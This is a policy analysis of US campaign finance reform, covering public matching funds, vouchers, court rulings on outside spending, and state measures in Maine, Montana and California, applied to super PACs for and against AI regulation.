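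There is better evidence that limits redirect money. Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner argue in *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* (2015) that independent groups play a larger part in states that restrict what parties can raise and spend. Fremeth and colleagues also found that companies lobby more when they reach the limit on PAC gifts. Groups may also change when they spend. Some people the Government Accountability Office interviewed in Maine and Arizona said the timing of independent spending had changed under public funding. At the time, both states gave publicly funded candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups spent heavily, so groups had good reason to wait until it was too late for the candidate to use the extra money.

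Reformers who accept that limits on political money mostly redirect it have argued for giving candidates baseline funding and dropping most of the limits. *Reform in an Age of Networked Campaigns* (2010), by Michael Malbin, Anthony Corrado, Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein, makes this case. It argues that continued spending by large donors matters little as long as candidates without such donors can be heard. The results in New York City and Seattle fit this view, and so does the estimate for Bores, up to a point. But baseline funding only helps candidates compete, and does nothing about the gratitude a winner may feel towards a super PAC that helped, or about a member who would rather avoid a race against super PAC spending.

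### Lifting the spending limit

A programme that limits what its participants can spend can put them at a disadvantage against an outside group that has no limit. Seattle deals with this by releasing candidates from the limit, as it did for both finalists for mayor in 2025. In 2019 the commission also let several council candidates exceed the limit because of outside spending against them or for their opponents. New York City raises its limit only in response to a rival candidate's spending, so Fix the City's $25 million did not raise Mamdani's limit.

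Lifting Seattle's spending limit solves only part of the problem, because candidates must then raise the extra money privately, in the last weeks of the campaign and under attack. Large donors are the quickest source, so when candidates are most vulnerable, the programme sends them back to the people it was meant to free them from. New York State has no spending limit, but its candidates face the same difficulty once they reach the cap on public money.

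Since the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's version in 2011, a programme cannot pay candidates extra public money when they come under attack. It can still set a generous cap for everyone from the start, as New York City has gradually done. In 2018 the city's board proposed letting public money cover up to 75% of the spending limit, as Schaffer told the charter commission, and the share is now eight-ninths. But a cap high enough for the worst case is expensive. Raising it to $8.1 million for four candidates in the 12th District could have cost the public up to $32.4 million for a single primary. The programme would also have to offer the same terms in every district, even though Leading the Future could concentrate its spending on one race.

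Some candidates leave the public financing programme instead, as Mamdani plans to do in his re-election campaign. The programme would have limited his spending and the size of his donations, as Jewish Insider's *How socialist candidates cashed in during the left-wing wave* (2026) points out. As an incumbent with a national following, he can raise plenty of money without matching funds, and the super PACs that opposed him in 2025 could return in 2029.

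### Public money against safety groups

Matching funds would also offset spending by outside groups that want stricter AI laws. With a 6-to-1 match, 510 people giving $200 each would have brought Laurie Buckhout enough public money to equal the $612,000 that Guardrails Alliance spent on the other side in North Carolina. Gabe Evans, whom Public First spent $600,000 trying to defeat in Colorado, would have needed 500 such donors. A match could easily offset attacks of this size, so a federal programme would weaken the pro-regulation networks in the kind of race where they have been spending.

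The safety camp might still come out ahead, because public money follows small donors and AI regulation is popular. In a related point, Malbin told the New York charter commission in 2019 that he worried vouchers might strengthen groups with large memberships, such as the National Rifle Association. The AI industry has no mass membership, but it has thousands of well-paid employees. If 1,000 of them each gave $200 to the same candidate, a 6-to-1 match would bring in $1.2 million of public money.

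Without a residence rule, some of this money would go to candidates like Bores. Donors in Berkeley, California, gave him more than donors in Manhattan did, and City & State traces this to his contacts in technology and in the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of money into AI safety. A national match would have multiplied the small gifts among those donations, along with any from OpenAI employees to his opponents. Matching only residents' gifts, as New York State does, would stop people in both camps from using public money to influence distant races. It would also have left Bores with about $230,000 against $8.1 million.

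## A programme for Congress: design, cost and timing

The For the People Act would have matched small donations at 6 to 1, the ratio used in the estimate for Alex Bores, and tested vouchers in a pilot. The Freedom to Vote Act contained a narrower version. Neither bill has become law.

### What a federal match might cost

The table gives a rough idea of the cost by scaling figures from existing programmes in Seattle and New York up to the whole country or to all 435 House districts. These are extrapolations, not official estimates for either bill.

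| Starting point | Calculation | Cost per two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle's vouchers in 2025 | $5.65 million, in a city about the size of a House district, × 435 | $2.5 billion |
| New York State's 2027 budget for its programme | Just under $6 per resident × 340 million people | $2.0 billion |
| New York's cap for a candidate for governor | $3.5 million × two nominees × 435 | $3.0 billion |

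The $3.0 billion figure comes closest to the scale of House campaigns. It overstates the cost because many nominees, especially in safe seats, would never raise enough small donations to reach the cap, but it also omits the cost of primaries, where AI groups do most of their spending. None of the figures allows properly for Senate races, which cost far more.

A programme costing $2 billion to $3 billion every two years would add about 0.02% to the federal budget, but it would cost 25 to 40 times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026. It would also offset money from every other industry, but it would be poor value for someone who cared only about AI.

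Eligibility rules also affect the cost. New York requires 5,000 matchable donations from a candidate for governor and 75 from an Assembly candidate. If House candidates needed just 75, almost any organised campaign would qualify, and the programme could end up funding a dozen candidates in an open primary. A threshold of 5,000 would keep the cost down but shut out most newcomers, who gain the most from public money.

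Seattle pays for its programme with a dedicated property tax, while New York's money comes through the annual state budget, where legislators could cut it. A California initiative that failed in 2006 would have funded its programme by raising taxes on corporations and banks. The state's Proposition 15, which failed in 2010, would have raised charges on lobbyists, according to California Choices' *Proposition 15 (2010)*.

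A charge on technology companies' lobbying would fund little of a national programme, though it suits a reform aimed at industry influence. At their early 2026 rate, the 11 companies that Issue One tracks and their trade associations would spend about $167 million on federal lobbying over two years. Even a 100% charge on that spending would cover only about 7% of a $2.5 billion programme.

### The Federal Election Commission

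The Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law, is the obvious body to run a federal programme. In 2026 it lacked the quorum to rule on the Campaign Legal Center's complaint against Leading the Future's super PACs. Without a quorum, it presumably could not adopt rules for a new programme either. The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them, so a president who opposed the programme could delay it after it became law by leaving seats empty.

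The commission would also have to check far more donors than any state or city programme does now. With a 6-to-1 match, a candidate would need about 2,900 people giving $200 each to reach a $3.5 million cap on matching funds. If two nominees in every House district reached it, the commission would have to check about 2.5 million donors, roughly 50 times the number of small donors in New York's 2024 legislative races. Federal campaigns now have to name only donors who give more than $200, so they would need to start submitting records of their smallest gifts.

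Congress could give the job to a new agency instead, as New York State did with its Public Campaign Finance Board. It would not depend on the commission's quorum, but it would have to hire staff and write its rules from scratch.

A voucher pilot would need less money and fewer staff than a national scheme. It would also show whether Republicans outside Seattle use vouchers. Members would probably want results from at least one election before extending vouchers nationwide, so a pilot would delay a national scheme by two years or more.

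### California's Proposition 4

In November 2026 California voters rejected Proposition 4, which would have lifted the state's 1988 ban on public financing. CalMatters' *Prop 4 fails, ending latest effort to allow taxpayer funding* (2026) reported on November 19 that the defeat was official. Three state legislators, a Democrat, a Republican and an independent, wrote the ban because they thought there was already too much money in politics, and nearly 60% of voters approved it, according to CalMatters' *Should California taxpayers chip in to fund political campaigns?* (2026).

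California legislators cannot lift the state's ban on public campaign financing by themselves, because voters enacted it. They tried in 2016, but a court overturned their law (Ballotpedia, *California Allow Public Financing of Election Campaigns Measure (2026)*). They later passed Senate Bill 42, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, to put the question to voters (Ballotpedia, *California voters will decide on a proposition to allow public financing*, 2025).

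Proposition 4 would have let the state, counties and cities set up their own public financing programmes, but would not have created one itself. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 4* (2026) describes a few rules common to all programmes. Candidates would have had to show broad support in their district and accept spending limits, and no programme could have used money meant for education, transport or public safety. Five cities, including Los Angeles, San Francisco and Oakland, already have programmes, because California's ban on public campaign financing does not cover city elections in certain cities with their own charters.

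The measure also included a method for dealing with outside spending. A programme could have raised a participating candidate's spending limit, up to this maximum:

maximum limit for candidate i = highest (Fⱼ + Sⱼ − Aⱼ) among the rivals + Aᵢ − Sᵢ

F is a candidate's own funds, counted only up to the spending limit, S is independent spending in support of the candidate, and A is independent spending against the candidate. If two candidates have $1 million each and a super PAC spends $800,000 attacking one of them, the attacked candidate's limit could rise to $1.8 million. If a super PAC supporting that candidate also spent $800,000, the limit would fall back to $1 million. AI groups spent an average of about $800,000 per seat outside New York's 12th District.

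A federal bill could copy this approach, which is more precise than Seattle's practice of releasing candidates from the spending limit altogether. But like Seattle's rule, it only raises what candidates may spend and does not provide the extra $800,000.

The California Secretary of State's *Repeals Prohibition Against Public Funding of Election Campaigns*, in the official voter guide, gives both sides' arguments. Supporters said that more than $1 billion had gone into races for state office since 2020 and that matching would let candidates compete without rich donors. Opponents called the measure a "blank check" because, they said, it set no limit on the number of candidates or on what each could receive. They added that more than 60 people had run for governor in the June primary.

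Candidates who took public money would have had to accept a spending limit, contrary to the opponents' claim, although the measure left the amount to whoever designed each programme. The opponents were right that candidates could have combined public money with special-interest money, unless a programme's own rules prevented it.

The supporters' cost estimate of "as little as $1 per resident each year" was optimistic. New York has budgeted nearly six times that per resident for the 2027 fiscal year, and Seattle's new property tax comes to about $6 per resident a year.

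The League of Women Voters of California, the California Nurses Association and California Common Cause signed the arguments for the measure, and the state Democratic Party endorsed it. Two taxpayers' associations, the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce and former members of the state's campaign finance commission signed the arguments against it. No AI company signed for either side, although signatures do not show who paid for the campaigns.

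Probolsky Research's *A large group of voters say no to public funding* reports a pre-vote poll and attributes the opposition to worries about affordability, though that is the pollster's interpretation. The measure would have cost the state only a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Yu (2026) reports in *Prop. 4 fails, ending latest effort to allow taxpayer funding* that critics doubted the measure would work.

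Voters may also have been reluctant to approve programmes they had not seen in operation. Seattle's voters knew what their voucher programme did and what the average homeowner would pay when they renewed it. But California's Proposition 15 in 2010 was specific and small, and it still lost by 57.5% to 42.5%. It would have covered only candidates for secretary of state, who could have received at least $2.3 million each, according to AP's *Voters reject measure to fund political campaigns* (2010). Seattle's voters are also more liberal than California's.

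Public financing has recently made more progress in local government, where Seattle renewed its programme and three Maryland counties created new ones. Congress could adopt public financing without a referendum, but its members would be voting for an idea that one of the most Democratic states had just rejected, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress.

### Support in the new Congress

Members cannot introduce bills in the new Congress until it convenes in January 2027. In *A New Era of Reform* (2026), the Brennan Center's Michael Waldman already lists small-donor public financing among the reforms to pursue, along with a ban involving contractors and a constitutional amendment.

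Democratic politicians have promised less. *Restoring Faith in Government*, the anti-corruption agenda of the centrist House Democrats in the New Democrat Coalition, calls for the Freedom to Vote Act, a law against dark money and a constitutional amendment on outside spending, but does not mention public financing. A match could still become law as part of the Freedom to Vote Act, but the coalition presents that act as a way to protect voting rights, so its members might give up the match to win votes for the rest.

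During the 2026 campaign, the advocacy group End Citizens United persuaded 306 Democratic candidates to promise to refuse corporate PAC money, support a ban on stock trading by members of Congress and help get dark money out of elections. According to *A Trailblazing Anti-Corruption Agenda* (End Citizens United, 2026), at least 100 members of the incoming Congress refuse corporate PAC money, ten times as many as when the group launched that pledge.

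None of the three commitments concerns public financing. But members who have already given up PAC money would lose less by joining a programme that banned it, and the programme would change their fundraising less.

A programme would also need Republican votes in the Senate, and Republicans' low use of vouchers in Seattle would make those votes harder to win.

### The earliest election

President Trump could veto a bill that passed both chambers in 2027, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His term ends in January 2029, so if supporters have to wait for a new president, they would have to reintroduce the bill that year.

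New York City started matching donations one year after its programme was approved, Seattle started vouchers after two years, and Connecticut started grants after three. Oakland expected to need four years. The table applies these periods to a federal programme and gives the first regular congressional election after each.

| Time to set up | If the president signs in 2027 | If the president signs in 2029 |
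|---|---|---|
| One year, as in New York City | 2028 | 2030 |
| Two years, as in Seattle | 2030 | 2032 |
| Three years, as in Connecticut | 2030 | 2032 |
| Four years, as in Oakland | 2032 | 2034 |

If a veto holds until 2029, a programme could cover the November 2030 election at the earliest, and only if a national agency worked as fast as one city did. Texas holds its primaries in March, so a law signed in the spring of 2029 would leave less than a year before the first votes, and candidates would already be raising money. Congress could start with the 2030 general election and leave out the primaries, but the first full election cycle with public money would more likely be 2032.

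Members elected in November 2030 would take their seats in January 2031. Only a third of the Senate is up for election at a time, so it would be 2035 before every senator had faced an election with public money available. By January 2031, two full Congresses would have had the chance to pass or reject frontier AI bills. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at the end of 2028, even the parts with an 18-month delay would be in force by the middle of 2030.

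Public financing could affect members before the first payment. A member who expects to run with public money in 2030 has less reason to please donors in 2029. Connecticut's legislators were in the same position before their first grants. The effect would be weaker in Congress, because public money would cover less of a House campaign than a full grant covers of a Connecticut legislative campaign. It also could not start until the programme was law, or close to it.

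A late programme could still affect AI policy, because Congress will not settle the subject with one law. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue will need updating, and companies will ask for delays and exemptions, as European companies did after the AI Act passed. Publicly funded members would vote on those changes, but they would be amending a system that privately funded members had designed and that companies had already built their procedures around.

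Members who want to reduce the industry's influence before then have quicker options. The House can change its own rules in January 2027 without the Senate or the president.

### Whether the states can move sooner

Supporters of public financing can reply that Congress is the wrong place to start. States have passed all the frontier AI laws so far, and they can adopt public financing without waiting for a new president. A state that passed a matching law in 2027 could use it in the November 2028 elections if it moved as fast as New York City did. Its new legislators would take office at least two years before any publicly funded member of Congress.

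If the states' shared template becomes the national standard, as OpenAI wants, a legislator in New York or Illinois can influence the rules that developers follow nationwide.

But the states best placed to regulate AI have little public financing. New York is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws that publicly funds legislative candidates. California, where several leading developers are based, cannot create a state programme without another statewide vote.

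Illinois, which has the strictest of the three laws, may be the best remaining state for a programme. According to the supporters of Proposition 4, California is the only state that bans public financing, so Illinois would not need to repeal a ban first. At New York's cost per resident, an Illinois programme would cost about $75 million in an election year.

State programmes could not protect state AI laws from Congress. None of the three serious federal bills in December 2026 would override stronger state laws, but the new Congress can write different ones. If the industry won preemption before 2031, all the members who voted for it would have paid for their campaigns with private money, regardless of how the states financed their own elections.

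## Limits on outside spending: court rulings and new state laws

Public financing does not limit super PAC spending, and Congress may not have a programme running before 2030. Many reformers would rather limit the spending directly. For 50 years the Supreme Court has let legislators cap what people give to candidates but not what they spend independently. Voters in several states are now testing ways around that rule.

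### From Buckley to the super PAC

In 1974, after Watergate, Congress limited gifts to a federal candidate to $1,000 per election. It also limited independent spending for or against a candidate to $1,000 a year. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court upheld the limit on gifts but struck down the limit on independent spending.

The justices reasoned that a spending limit directly reduces how much people can say, because almost every way of reaching a large audience costs money. A limit on gifts restricts donors less, since a small gift still expresses support and donors can still speak for themselves. Large gifts also risk what the Court called quid pro quo corruption, in which the candidate does something in return. The Court thought independent spending much less dangerous, because candidates who have not arranged an advertisement may find it useless and cannot easily trade favours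 for it. The justices refused to let Congress limit spending merely to make the influence of rich and poor citizens more equal.

*Buckley* also upheld public financing for presidential candidates, including a spending limit for those who took the money. Seattle and New York City can likewise limit their participants' spending because those candidates accept the limit in return for public funds.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the protection of independent spending to companies and unions. A conservative nonprofit wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 presidential primaries, but federal law barred corporations from paying for such material. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". Justice John Paul Stevens warned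 in dissent that voters would conclude that "large spenders call the tune". Eight of the nine justices upheld the rules requiring spenders to identify themselves.

Two months later, the federal appeals court in Washington made super PACs possible with its decision in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. It held that the $5,000 yearly limit on contributions to political committees could not apply to groups that only spend independently, because if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can the contributions that pay for it. The Supreme Court never reviewed the decision (Bangor Daily News, 2025), but other courts have almost always followed it.

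### State policy after Citizens United

Before 2010, about half the states banned corporations from spending independently on state elections. *Citizens United* ended all those bans at once and left the other states' rules on such spending unchanged. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (2021), by Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines, uses the unaffected states to predict how policy in each affected state would have developed without the ruling, then compares the prediction with what happened.

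Gilens and colleagues found that states that lost their bans adopted more corporate-friendly policies on issues with broad effects on companies, but did not shift on issues that mattered little to companies. This is evidence against a general move to the right after Republicans won many state legislatures in November 2010, since such a move would have changed other policies too. The evidence is not conclusive, because legislators elected during a slump may have put business policy first for reasons unrelated to the bans.

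The spending may have worked by changing who won elections. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams (2016) found that Republicans' chances of winning state house seats rose by about four percentage points where the bans ended. This fits Brian Roberts's view that AI groups spend to elect people who already agree with them.

Together, these studies are better evidence that money changes state law than most of the research on direct contributions, and they cover a kind of spending that public financing does not restrict. They are less informative about AI because Gilens and colleagues measured broad business policy, on which the parties already differed, whereas AI safety bills have drawn support from both parties.

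### Why public money cannot follow an attack

Arizona's programme once gave participating candidates more money in response to outside spending. Each participant received an initial grant. If a privately funded rival's spending, plus outside spending on the rival's side, exceeded the grant, the state paid the participant roughly one dollar for each further dollar, until the participant's total reached three times the grant. Under that formula, a candidate with a $3.5 million grant who faced an attack as large as the one on Alex Bores would have received more than $4 million extra.

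Five justices struck down the extra payments in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the rule penalised speech, because each additional dollar a group spent against a candidate gave that candidate another dollar. The group could avoid this only by changing its message or keeping quiet. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that Arizona had stopped nobody from speaking and had paid for more speech.

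The majority objected to the trigger and did not question public financing itself. A programme could therefore raise its cap for everyone, or pay every participant a second instalment in the last month of a campaign, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

### Party money after NRSC v. FEC

On June 30, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC v. FEC*). The limits for a national party committee had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and up to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate. The Trump administration declined to defend them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for six justices and overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld the limits.

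The government had once justified the limits partly as a check on donors' "undue influence". Kavanaugh held that this is no longer a valid reason. The government may limit campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, the exchange of money for an official act, and not to stop donors from gaining gratitude, access or influence.

That left the argument that donors could use a party to get around the limits on gifts to candidates. Kavanaugh accepted the aim of preventing this but thought other rules served it well enough. The law caps gifts to candidates, treats a gift to a party as a gift to a candidate if the donor earmarks it for that candidate, and requires parties to disclose their donors and spending. The majority also relied on the experience of the states, most of which let parties coordinate with candidates largely as they like, because no evidence of this kind of corruption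 had emerged there.

Kagan, again in dissent, set out how a donor could get around the cap. A candidate forms a joint fundraising committee with the national party and its 50 state parties, and the donor writes it one cheque:

$7,000 (candidate) + $44,300 (national party) + 50 × $10,000 (state parties) = $551,300

Most state parties then pass their share to the national party, sometimes on the same day. Before the ruling, the national party could pay for very little of the candidate's campaign with that money. Now it can pay for everything from advertising to office rent. Kavanaugh answered that any agreement to direct the money to one candidate would break the earmarking rules. Kagan thought no agreement was necessary, because the donor and the candidate would both understand where the money was going.

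Kagan is more persuasive on the practical question of enforcement. Earmarking is hard to prove when nobody has to give an instruction, and the Federal Election Commission lacked a quorum in 2026. The majority replied that weak enforcement does not entitle Congress to restrict speech, but this constitutional argument does not solve the practical problem.

The ruling makes public financing's task harder. With a 6-to-1 match, 394 people would have to give $200 each to bring a candidate as much as one donor can now route through the parties. If 100 AI executives and investors each gave the full amount, the total would be about $55 million, or 70% of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026. In *NRSC v. FEC*, a law firm's briefing for clients, Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026) expect parties to attract more donors but super PACs to remain popular.

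A federal programme could require participants to refuse party payments above a set amount, because *Buckley* allows conditions on candidates who choose public money. But candidates would then give up far more by joining than they would have before June 2026.

Outside groups still cannot coordinate their spending with candidates beyond the ordinary contribution limits. Kavanaugh stated that the decision did not address this rule, but Kagan suggested that readers of the Court's recent decisions "might reasonably beware". If this rule also fell, Leading the Future could plan its advertising with the candidates it supports and use $25 million gifts to pay their bills.

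### The case for leaving spending free

Reaching millions of voters costs money, so a cap on spending for election messages also limits political speech. Incumbents would write the cap, and they are already well known and benefit when challengers and critics have less to spend. For this reason, the Supreme Court will not let legislators decide how much political speech is too much, or restrict some speakers to give others more relative influence.

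Defenders of the rulings also doubt that anyone can separate proper from improper influence. Unions, churches, environmental groups and companies all help candidates they agree with and hope those candidates will remember their help. Kavanaugh, quoting earlier decisions, described it as part of democracy for supporters to back people who share their beliefs and expect them to be responsive. Bribery is different and is already a crime. The American Civil Liberties Union, not usually an ally of big business, supported the challengers in *Citizens United*.

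The AI elections support this view. The same right let Leading the Future attack Bores and Public First spend more to defend him. For a safety group without a large lobbying staff, an advertisement about a senator's record may be the cheapest way to be heard. Voters could also reject the candidates the advertisements praised, as they did in South Carolina. A ban on outside spending would have silenced both camps in a dispute that most voters had barely heard of.

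Kavanaugh wrote that "More speech is generally better than less speech". Someone who agrees can still support matching funds or vouchers, which let more candidates speak without silencing anyone. They may object to the cost, or to paying for candidates they dislike, but those objections concern public spending more than free speech.

The free-speech argument is less convincing when outside spending works as a threat. A senator who drops an AI bill to avoid $8 million in attack ads has taken no money and made no bargain, so the law does not treat the decision as corruption. The Court reasons that ads work only by persuading voters, who have the final say. But AI groups' ads seldom mention AI, so voters judge the senator on other subjects, not on the dispute that led to the ads, while the senator learns that regulating AI can bring such attacks. Nobody has found a way to limit this pressure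 without also limiting ordinary criticism of politicians.

### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

Maine's reformers accept that independent spending is protected and try to limit the contributions that fund it. In November 2024, voters there approved a $5,000 yearly limit on what anyone may give a political committee for independent expenditures in state and local races. The measure won 74.9% of the vote, according to *If not now, when?* (Lessig, 2026). Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor whose group, Equal Citizens, is helping to defend the measure.

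Lessig thinks the *SpeechNow* judges made a mistake in logic. *Citizens United* concerned the link between a candidate and the group that speaks. The law counts spending that those two coordinate as a contribution, but no such rule keeps the donor away from the candidate. A senator could promise a vote to someone who gives $10 million to a super PAC, and the super PAC could then spend the money without ever talking to the senator. The gift would be part of a bribe even though the spending was independent. Equal Citizens (2025) adds that the Supreme Court has consistently accepted contribution limits as a way to prevent such bargains.

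Two Maine committees sued, and in July 2025 Magistrate Judge Karen Frink Wolf of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine struck down the cap in *Dinner Table Action et al. v. William J. Schneider*. Wolf accepted for the sake of argument that a gift to a super PAC could be half of a corrupt bargain. But *Citizens United* had held that the risk of corruption from independent spending was too small to justify a limit, and she reasoned that the risk from gifts to the groups that spend must be smaller still, because the donor is one step further from the candidate. Lessig overstates what Wolf conceded when he presents the ruling as the first time a federal judge acknowledged that such gifts corrupt.

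Wolf's step-by-step reasoning is also open to Lessig's objection. Giving through a super PAC puts a donor further from the candidate only if the money's path is what matters. If the two have already made a bargain, the super PAC's independence does not undo it. The defenders also argued that the framers worried about officials depending on people other than the voters, and that such dependence should count as corruption. Wolf could not consider that argument because Supreme Court precedent recognises only quid pro quo corruption.

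The federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on July 29, 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). No ruling had appeared by early December.

A win there would probably send the question to the Supreme Court, where Maine's prospects look poor. In *NRSC v. FEC*, decided a month before the Boston hearing, six justices signed a majority opinion that said super PACs "have a First Amendment right to receive and spend unlimited money" and cited *SpeechNow*. The ruling did not depend on that sentence, so it does not formally settle Maine's case.

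If Maine did win in the Supreme Court, the ruling could quickly affect congressional races, even though Maine's law covers only state and local ones. Congress never repealed the federal $5,000 limit that *SpeechNow* set aside, so the ruling could revive it without a new statute. Funding an attack the size of the one on Bores would then take at least 1,620 donors.

Wealthy people could still get around the cap, because *Buckley* lets them spend any amount on their own advertisements. Marc Andreessen, for example, could spend $25 million himself, though the advertisements would have to carry his name. If he pooled his money with Ben Horowitz's, the two would become a political committee subject to the limit.

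### Montana's Initiative 194

Montana's approach relies on corporate law. States charter corporations and decide what powers they have, and Initiative 194 removes the power to spend money on elections. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, developed the theory. He argues that *Citizens United* protects corporations' right to use the powers they have but does not require states to grant them the power to spend on elections.

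Voters approved the measure by 65% to 34% on November 3, 2026. The Montana Republican Party and several nonprofits sued that night, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). Unless a court blocks it, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers spending on local, state and federal elections, with an exemption for news corporations, according to Winger's *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending* (2026). The party is not a corporation, but it says it relies on corporate money for its independent spending.

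Montana had an earlier ban on corporate election spending, passed in 1912 when copper companies dominated its politics. Its highest court upheld the ban after *Citizens United*, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2012 in a single paragraph. Moore's theory is new, but a court may well decide that denying corporations the power to spend amounts to the same ban. The *Citizens United* majority had already rejected the idea that a state can require corporations to give up free-speech rights in return for the advantages of incorporation, and redefining corporate powers may not get around that.

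The sponsors may also have trouble appealing a loss. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, will not defend the measure in federal court (Ambarian 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and the group behind it has asked to do so (O'Brien 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban on corporate*). In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California initiative could not appeal on the state's behalf when its officials declined to. If Montana's sponsors lose and no state official appeals, their theory might never reach a higher court.

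A third problem is that federal campaign finance law expressly overrides state laws on federal elections, and AI groups have spent mostly on congressional races, including one for a House seat in Montana.

Other states are interested all the same. Hawaii's legislature passed a similar law in May 2026, which is also in court, and Moore says leaders from dozens of states have been in touch. A similar law in Delaware could have the largest effect, because most big American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are chartered there. But Delaware gets a large share of its revenue from those companies, and they could move their charters elsewhere.

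### Contractors and foreign owners

Courts have been more willing to uphold narrower bans. Federal contractors may not contribute to federal candidates, parties or political committees, and in 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. unanimously upheld the ban on contributions to candidates and parties. Companies that want government work have an obvious motive to buy favour and are obvious targets for extortion by officials.

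The Federal Election Commission has applied the ban to super PACs too. It fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for giving $200,000 in 2015 to a super PAC supporting Hillary Clinton. That fine was 17% of the contribution, a modest deterrent. The ban also has gaps. The commission has let a parent company give when the contracts belonged to a subsidiary, and executives may give from their own funds.

In 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The federal ban on contributions by contractors would keep those companies from giving to super PACs while they held the contracts, but it would not bind OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as an individual. Connecticut also bars senior people at state contractors from giving to state candidates, and a federal appeals court upheld that rule in 2010. A similar federal rule covering super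 PACs might stop Brockman's gifts, though courts would probably be less willing to uphold limits on funding independent spending than limits on gifts to candidates.

Organisers in Michigan proposed a related measure for the 2026 ballot that would bar political giving by the state's regulated utilities and by companies with large state contracts. The theory is the same, since these companies depend on the state to set their prices or pay them for their work. The measure could affect the politics of data centres, which buy their electricity from those utilities, but it would do little to limit influence on frontier AI bills because the two networks' largest donors are investors and executives.

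Foreign citizens, companies and governments may not spend on American elections, and the Supreme Court upheld that ban in 2012. Seattle and Maine have tried to extend it to companies with some foreign ownership. In 2020, soon after Amazon spent on the city's council races, Seattle barred companies from spending on its elections if one foreign investor owns at least 1% of them or foreign investors together own at least 5%. In 2023 Maine's voters barred spending by companies in which a foreign government owns at least 5%.

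On July 11, 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking Maine's version, according to the Maine Ethics Commission. A federal judge has since permanently blocked important parts of it, according to an October report by Free Speech For People (2026), which supports the law. The main weakness is that a low ownership threshold bars a mostly American-owned company from election spending because of a minority foreign shareholder who may have no say in its politics.

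A foreign-ownership rule like Seattle's would cover some AI developers. The Japanese company SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, far above Seattle's threshold. The ownership disclosures in New York's RAISE Act would make such a rule easier to enforce. But the rule would not cover the Brockmans' donations to Leading the Future, because they are American and gave as individuals.

### Naming the donors

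Disclosure is the reform most likely to survive in court. *Buckley*, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* all upheld it, and Kavanaugh relied on it in *NRSC v. FEC* as a reason limits were unnecessary. Courts still require careful drafting. Wolf struck down a part of Maine's initiative that would have made groups name even their smallest donors, because the state had no good reason to expose someone who gave $20. Wolf contrasted it with a Rhode Island law, upheld by the appeals court, that covered only donors of more than $1,000 and let them opt out of having their money spent on elections.

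Arizona has gone furthest in tracing money to its source. A law that voters approved in 2022 requires groups that spend heavily on campaigns to name the original source of donations above $5,000, even if the money has passed through other organisations. In Congress, the DISCLOSE Act would require groups that spend on elections to name donors of $10,000 or more. In 2022 it received 49 votes in the Senate, with 49 against, short of the 60 it needed.

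Among the AI networks, a disclosure law would mostly reveal who funds Public First's nonprofit, because Leading the Future's main donors are already public. The law could also cover Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, if that group spent money on elections. Requiring super PACs to name their final suppliers would reveal more about Leading the Future, because it would show who was behind the network's Delaware companies.

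Disclosure reduces spending only if donors dislike publicity, and Andreessen and Horowitz evidently do not mind it. Disclosure may still make the spending less effective if voters learn who paid for an advertisement and distrust the source. Voters are unlikely to see a filing on a government website. They would be more likely to learn who paid if the advertisement itself had to name the largest donors, as California requires for many state campaigns.

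### A constitutional amendment

A constitutional amendment could overrule all these decisions at once by letting Congress and the states set reasonable limits on raising and spending campaign money. It would need two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so 13 states could block it. In the closest recent attempt, a 2014 Senate vote, 54 senators supported such an amendment and 42 opposed it, but it needed 67 votes to pass.

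Ratification would only allow Congress to set limits, and the networks could spend without limit until Congress passed a law doing so. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2014 amendment because it would have given politicians power over speech about themselves, and courts would have had to decide how far that power extended to books, films and campaign groups. Supporters reply that Britain and Canada limit outside election spending and still have free elections. The amendment is far too slow for a frontier AI bill that Congress might take up in 2027.

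### The rules applied to AI donors

The table applies each reform, on the generous assumption that it survived in court and covered federal elections, to the gifts already described.

| Reform | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs | Cuts Andreessen's and Horowitz's $25 million each to $5,000 a year per committee; same limit for the Brockmans and the firm | Cuts Dario Amodei's $1 million and the nonprofit's $24.3 million in the same way |
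| Ban on corporate election spending | Stops Andreessen Horowitz's gifts as a firm if the ban covers such firms; no effect on the founders or the Brockmans | Stops the nonprofit's $24.3 million if it is incorporated; no effect on $3.15 million from Anthropic's executives and staff |
| Contractor ban | Stops none of the individuals' gifts | Would bar Anthropic from funding elections, which its terms already rule out |
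| Foreign-ownership limit | Stops none of the individuals' gifts | Could bar Anthropic, with the same result |
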